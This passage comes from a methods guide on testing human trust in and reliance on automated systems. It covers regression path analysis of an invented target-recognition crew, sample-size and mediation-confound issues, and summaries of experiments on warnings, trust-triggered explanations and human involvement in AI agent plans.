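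A tester would need nearly 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 across operators, so a small field test should again concentrate on changes within each person.

### Using intention to locate the break

Measuring reliance intention as well as trust helps a tester find out whether trust fails to predict intention or intention fails to predict behaviour. The intention question should match the behaviour as closely as possible. Before a run, the tester could ask, "Of the next 20 boxes the system draws in haze, how many will you report without checking?" and then count how many the crew member reports unchecked. The invented results below are averages for one crew using the same system in the same haze.

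| Run | Trust (1 to 7) | Boxes they meant to report unchecked | Boxes they did report unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4.6 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Busy radio | 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Quiet, with orders to report quickly | 4.6 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

On the busy run, the crew meant to check most of the boxes but did not, probably because they lacked time, so their reliance did not match their intention. On the run with orders to report quickly, they did what they meant to do, but the orders had changed their intention without changing their trust. A tester who measured only trust and reliance would see the same pattern on both runs, because trust stayed steady while the crew reported more boxes without checking them.

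Stating a number in advance may make people stick to it, so the tester should ask only half the crew for their intentions before each run and check whether the other half behave differently.

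## Analysing the results and choosing a remedy

If testers measure every step of the chain in the same operators, they can estimate how strongly each step is linked to the next. This analysis comes before any decision to retrain the crew or redesign the system, because a remedy aimed at the wrong link is unlikely to help.

### The chain as regression equations

In this invented data set, 200 crew members work with the target-recognition system in haze. They estimate how many of its next 100 boxes will be right (perceived performance), rate how well they understand the system, and rate how much they trust it. They then say what share of the boxes they will report without checking, and the tester records the share they actually report unchecked. The two beliefs, perceived performance and understanding, are uncorrelated to keep the arithmetic simple.

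The tester standardises each measure, expressing it as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Regression then finds the weights that best predict one measure from others:

> trust = 0.5 × performance + 0.3 × understanding + error
>
> intention = 0.6 × trust + error
>
> reliance = 0.3 × intention + 0.16 × performance + error

Each weight is a path coefficient. The 0.5 means that if two crew members have equal understanding but one scores a standard deviation higher on perceived performance, that person's trust is on average 0.5 standard deviations higher.

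An indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along a route. The indirect effect of performance on reliance through trust and intention is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. The table shows this route for a crew member whose perceived performance is one standard deviation above average.

| Measure | One standard deviation | Expected difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived performance | 12 boxes in 100 | 12 boxes in 100 |
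| Trust (1 to 7) | 1.2 points | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 points |
| Boxes they mean to report unchecked | 25 percentage points | 0.5 × 0.6 × 25 = 7.5 percentage points |
| Boxes they do report unchecked | 20 percentage points | 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 percentage points |

For understanding, the indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.054, or about 1.1 percentage points. Because the links are multiplied together, an indirect effect shrinks quickly along a chain, even when each link is moderately strong.

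The 0.16 in the last equation is a direct path from perceived performance to reliance, which the chain omits. The total effect of perceived performance on reliance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so nearly two-thirds of it bypasses trust and intention. The crew may have learned which boxes are safe to leave alone, regardless of how much they say they trust the system. A tester should check for such paths at every step by adding the earlier measures to each equation and seeing whether their coefficients are close to zero.

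Measurement error in trust can also produce a false direct path from performance to intention. Suppose performance affects intention only through trust, with true coefficients of 0.5 from performance to trust and 0.6 from trust to intention. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a regression of intention on trust and performance would give coefficients of about 0.50 for trust instead of 0.60, and about 0.08 for performance instead of zero.

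### How many operators the analysis needs

If the direct path were zero, the correlation between perceived performance and reliance would be only 0.09. The table shows how many operators a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting correlations of different sizes.

| Correlation | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 (intention and reliance) | About 85 |
| 0.09 (performance and reliance) | About 970 |
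| 0.054 (understanding and reliance) | About 2,700 |

Testing each link separately needs far fewer operators than testing the correlation between the first and last variables. A study with about 90 operators has an 80% chance of detecting the weakest link on the path from performance, and would almost certainly detect the stronger ones. *Required Sample Size to Detect the Mediated Effect* (Fritz and MacKinnon, 2007) gives the sample sizes needed for six common tests of an indirect effect.

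With 200 crew members, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect of 0.09 runs from about 0.05 to 0.14. With 12, even an observed correlation of 0.30 between intention and reliance would have an interval from about −0.33 to 0.75, so a field test of that size is too small for a path analysis across operators. Testing link by link is easier, but it also assumes that each link is causal, and adding more operators can't verify that.

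### Why randomising the beliefs is not enough

A tester could randomly assign half the crew to see the system's good record and the other half to receive a briefing on how it works. The groups would be alike on average beforehand, so later differences in trust or reliance would come from the record, the briefing or chance. But this does not randomise trust itself, because crew members who saw the same record will still trust the system to different degrees for their own reasons.

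Randomly assigning people to a condition does not randomly assign the mediator, the step between the condition and the outcome. The mediator and the outcome may therefore share an unmeasured cause. *Description, prediction and causation* calls this the "mediation paradox". Pirlott and MacKinnon (2016), in *Design approaches to experimental mediation*, note that the problem is common in social psychology experiments, and *Applying causal mediation methods to clinical trial data* describes the same problem in randomised trials of treatments.

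An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose trust has no effect on reliance. Seeing the record raises trust by 0.5 and reliance by 0.3, because the crew learn which boxes they can skip. Doubt about their own eyesight raises both trust and reliance by 0.4. If the tester leaves this doubt out of the regression, the coefficient on trust is 0.4 × 0.4/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.21, and the apparent indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.11. The tester would then attribute more than a third of the record's effect on reliance to trust, when the true share is zero.

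Measuring self-confidence and adding it to the equation would solve that problem. Testers can't list every shared cause, but they can calculate how strong a missing one would have to be to explain a link. In the main data set, a missing cause that correlated at about 0.55 with both intention and reliance could produce the whole correlation of 0.3 between them. To produce the correlation of 0.6 between trust and intention, it would have to correlate at about 0.77 with both. These two ratings may well share an influence that strong, because operators give them minutes apart in response to similarly worded questions.

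Repeated measures rule out some of these rival explanations. If each operator does several runs and rates trust before each one, the tester can compare the same operator's high-trust and low-trust runs. Lasting differences between operators in eyesight, disposition or use of the rating scale then can't explain the result, and reliance on a run can't have caused a rating given before it. Twelve operators with eight runs each provide 12 × 7 = 84 independent comparisons within people, roughly as informative as 85 operators measured once, provided that one run doesn't affect the next. Anything that changes from run to run along with trust, such as tiredness, could still explain the result.

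Manipulating trust gives firmer evidence than measuring it alone. *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* describes a design that blocks the mediator to see whether the effect disappears. A tester could show all operators the same record of good performance and tell half of them, truthfully, that it belongs to an earlier version of the software. If trust and reliance both rise less in that half, it becomes more likely that the record affects reliance through trust.

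*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* proposes adding and removing features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others. For example, one group could see only the system's overall accuracy, and another could see its accuracy for each condition. Seeing overall accuracy can raise operators' trust but doesn't help them decide which boxes to check. If it changes reliance as much as seeing accuracy for each condition does, knowing which boxes to check is probably not the main reason the treatment changes reliance.

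Neither design isolates trust completely. In the chain, trust follows from beliefs, so almost anything that raises trust will also change a belief about the system.

### Matching the pattern to a remedy

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that a remedy works when people recognise which situations the system handles well and adjust their reliance accordingly. The table lists common patterns, their likely causes and a remedy to try for each.

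| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| High trust, but operators foresee few of the system's failures | They know its overall record but not where it fails | Practice on its typical failures, then another prediction test |
| Accurate beliefs about the system, but low use | It is awkward to start, saves little time, or operators overrate themselves | Fix the start-up steps; show operators their own accuracy beside the system's |
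| Good use at low risk, but needless checking at high risk | Operators fear blame, or don't know that their checks add nothing | Change who answers for an error; show how often their overrides were right |
| Good use at low risk, but unchecked boxes in haze at high risk | Operators don't adjust to the cost of an error, or lack time to check | Practice with costly errors; fewer other tasks |
| Estimates of accuracy don't change after errors | Operators miss the errors or dismiss them as glitches | Show the missed errors and what caused them |
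| Estimates change in the right direction, but too little | Operators give too much weight to earlier experience | A running score for each condition |
| Estimates change, but reliance doesn't | Habit, or no clear idea of what to do differently | A simple rule for when to check, or a prompt at the moment of choice |
| Operators rely more than they meant to | Too much other work | Fewer radio calls or a slower stream of boxes |

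The three rows about estimates follow a distinction in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which warns against treating all three as one failure to learn. More feedback might help an operator whose estimate has barely moved, but it would do little for one who already knows that the system performs poorly in haze and still accepts its boxes there. For the second operator, the paper suggests making the information easier to act on, for example by tying it to the specific decision.

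When operators have accurate beliefs about the system but seldom use it, they may be misjudging their own ability. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticises methods that calibrate trust using only the AI's confidence. An operator who sees "60% confident" may reasonably decide to do the task by hand, but this is the worse choice if their own chance of being right is 50%. The paper therefore proposes comparing the AI's chance of being right with the operator's. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites earlier research in which calibrating people's self-confidence improved team performance and made their reliance more rational.

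Each remedy in the table is a hypothesis, and few have been tested in a controlled trial. Most existing trials test prompts shown at the moment of choice or ways of involving people in the system's work.

### Warnings and explanations at the moment of choice

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested warnings that appear only when someone seems to trust a system too much. They infer this from the person's choices. Someone over-trusts the system if they use it when they would do better by hand, and under-trusts it if they work by hand when the system would do better.

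Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected it for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose automatic or manual inspection. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a storm arrived after the sixth checkpoint, when its accuracy dropped to 50%. People inspecting by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. One group never got cues, and each of the other groups got one of four kinds. Participants in those groups got a cue when they chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also chosen automatic inspection at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

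| Cue | Manual inspection, good weather | Manual inspection, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Message: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes on the drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without cues hardly changed their behaviour, although the indicator showed that the drone had become much worse. All four groups with cues did more manual inspections in the storm than before it, but only the group that got the written message did clearly more than the group without cues. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.18), although people who got the message were clearly better at telling potholes from clear road.

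This is good evidence that a well-timed message can change reliance, but Okamura and Yamada never asked participants how much they trusted the drone, so it doesn't show whether trust changed. Someone may have obeyed the message without changing their opinion. Of the 194 people who started, 78 steered off the route and ran out of time, so the results cover only the other 116. The experiment did not test under-trust.

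Applying the rule also requires knowing whether the person or the system is more accurate at that moment. The researchers had set up the task so that they knew this, but a fielded system with that information could often give the task to the more accurate one. The rule also ignores effort, so it would trigger a warning for the crew member in the earlier thin-haze example, who was right to accept the system's boxes to save time. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's accuracy by a factor that reflects their willingness to work by hand. In the thin-haze example, where the crew member is 95% accurate by hand and the system is 90% accurate, any factor below 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, would stop the warning.

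Srinivasan and Thomason later asked people to rate their trust in the AI and used the ratings to decide what help to give. The AI added reasons for its answer when a participant's last rating was below 5 out of 10, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when it was above 8. In their test with a real language model, 60 people answered science questions, half of them with this help.

| When the person and the AI first disagreed | Without help | With help |
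|---|---|---|
| Low trust: rejected correct advice | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust: accepted wrong advice | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust: final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing the same explanations to everyone all the time made them less useful, and in the doctors' diagnosis task it made decisions less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message saying that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

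These results show changes in reliance; trust triggered the help and was not the outcome measured. The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because the help may have changed who later reported low or high trust. The method also depends on asking people about their trust after every decision. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of decisions, their best estimate correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51 and was poor at identifying when trust was low or high. High trust may also be justified if the AI is much better at the task than the person.

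More recent work has not settled whether prompts improve trust itself. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that tracks a user's trust and the machine's performance during a task. Participants did not change their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the machine's performance got worse. An experimenter chose when to send prompts instead of sending them at random, so the results can't show what effect the prompts had.

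Help with calibration can also make people trust a system too little. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who had such help noticed when an AI was overconfident or underconfident. They then lost trust in its predictions as well as its confidence figures, and they more often failed to use it than people whose AI reported its confidence accurately. A crew member who learns that the system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence may likewise stop using boxes that are still useful.

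### Involving people in the system's work

Another idea is that people will judge a system more accurately if they take part in what it does. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an AI agent that handled everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest only watched.

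Involvement made no clear difference to people's trust ratings on a questionnaire. It also did not improve calibration, which the researchers measured as the share of cases in which people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Average calibration was 50% or 51% in all four groups. Three of the six original plans were correct, so someone who trusted every plan would have scored 50%. People rejected the flawed plans only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and group.

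Those three flawed plans were all for tasks that people considered riskier. People who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (a correlation of −0.29), but evidently not enough to catch the flaws. Because risk and plan quality varied together, the experiment can't show how either alone would affect calibration.

Involving people changed the success rate on some tasks. In a currency exchange, the agent's plan had merged two transactions into one step. The task always failed when people could not edit the plan, and 10–13% of attempts succeeded when they could. Letting people correct the agent's actions raised success in planning a trip from 3–6% to 22–23%. But when the plan for setting an alarm was already right, letting people edit it cut success from 89–95% to 75–82%. Overall success was 54% with no involvement and 56% when people could both edit plans and correct actions,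 and involvement raised workload. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass, so the success rates are out of date. With better plans, people would have fewer errors to fix but just as many chances to introduce new ones.

In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, one group saw only the system's final advice, which was right on seven claims out of ten. A second group also saw the system's intermediate steps. Two more groups worked through those steps themselves, and one of these groups also rated how useful each document was.

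| | Advice only | Steps shown | Worked through steps | Worked through steps and rated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 47% | 54% | 46% | 52% |
| Correct final answers | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |

People who worked through the steps agreed with the AI less, but the rate of switching did not clearly differ between groups (p = 0.38). Much of the drop in agreement may therefore come from their first answers, which they gave before they had any advice. Trust did not clearly change either.

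On the three claims where the advice was wrong, people who worked through the steps averaged 34% correct, the same as people who saw only the advice. They did better than the advice-only group on one claim (26% versus 9%) and worse on another (15% versus 33%). People who saw the steps without working through them averaged 24%. Working through the steps seems to have undone some of the harm from displaying them, but it took more effort.

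The table compares the four remedies.

| Remedy | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning after a doubtful choice | Not measured separately | Changed: 63% manual inspection instead of 22% |
| Explanations triggered by low or high trust | Used as the trigger | Changed: fewer errors of both kinds |
| Taking part in an agent's planning and actions | No clear change | People made many corrections, but those who only watched could make none |
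| Working through the system's steps | No clear change | Less agreement, but no clear change in switching |

None of the four changed trust alone. The explanation in the experiment on hostile intentions came closest to doing that.

### Trying a remedy on the invented crew

In the data from the 200 crew members, the link from intention to reliance is only half as strong as the link from trust to intention. Even a briefing that raised trust by a full standard deviation would raise reliance by only 0.6 × 0.3 × 20 = 3.6 percentage points. The tester therefore looks at what might keep the crew from doing what they intend. For example, radio calls may leave them too little time to check as many boxes as they meant to, as happened to the crew on the busy radio run.

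The tester randomly assigns half of the crew to work with a colleague who takes the calls. In haze, 60% of the system's boxes are correct, and crew members judge a box correctly 95% of the time when they check it. Assume they choose at random which boxes to check.

| | Own radio calls | Colleague takes the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Boxes they meant to report unchecked | 40% | 40% |
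| Boxes they did report unchecked | 70% | 45% |
| Wrong boxes stopped | 29% | 52% |
| Right boxes reported | 98.5% | 97% |

The crew now stop many more wrong boxes and lose very few right ones, although their trust is the same as before. They still miss nearly half of the wrong boxes, mainly because they never meant to check enough boxes. If a false report has serious consequences, the next remedy should aim to change how many boxes they intend to check, perhaps with a rule to check every box in thick haze.
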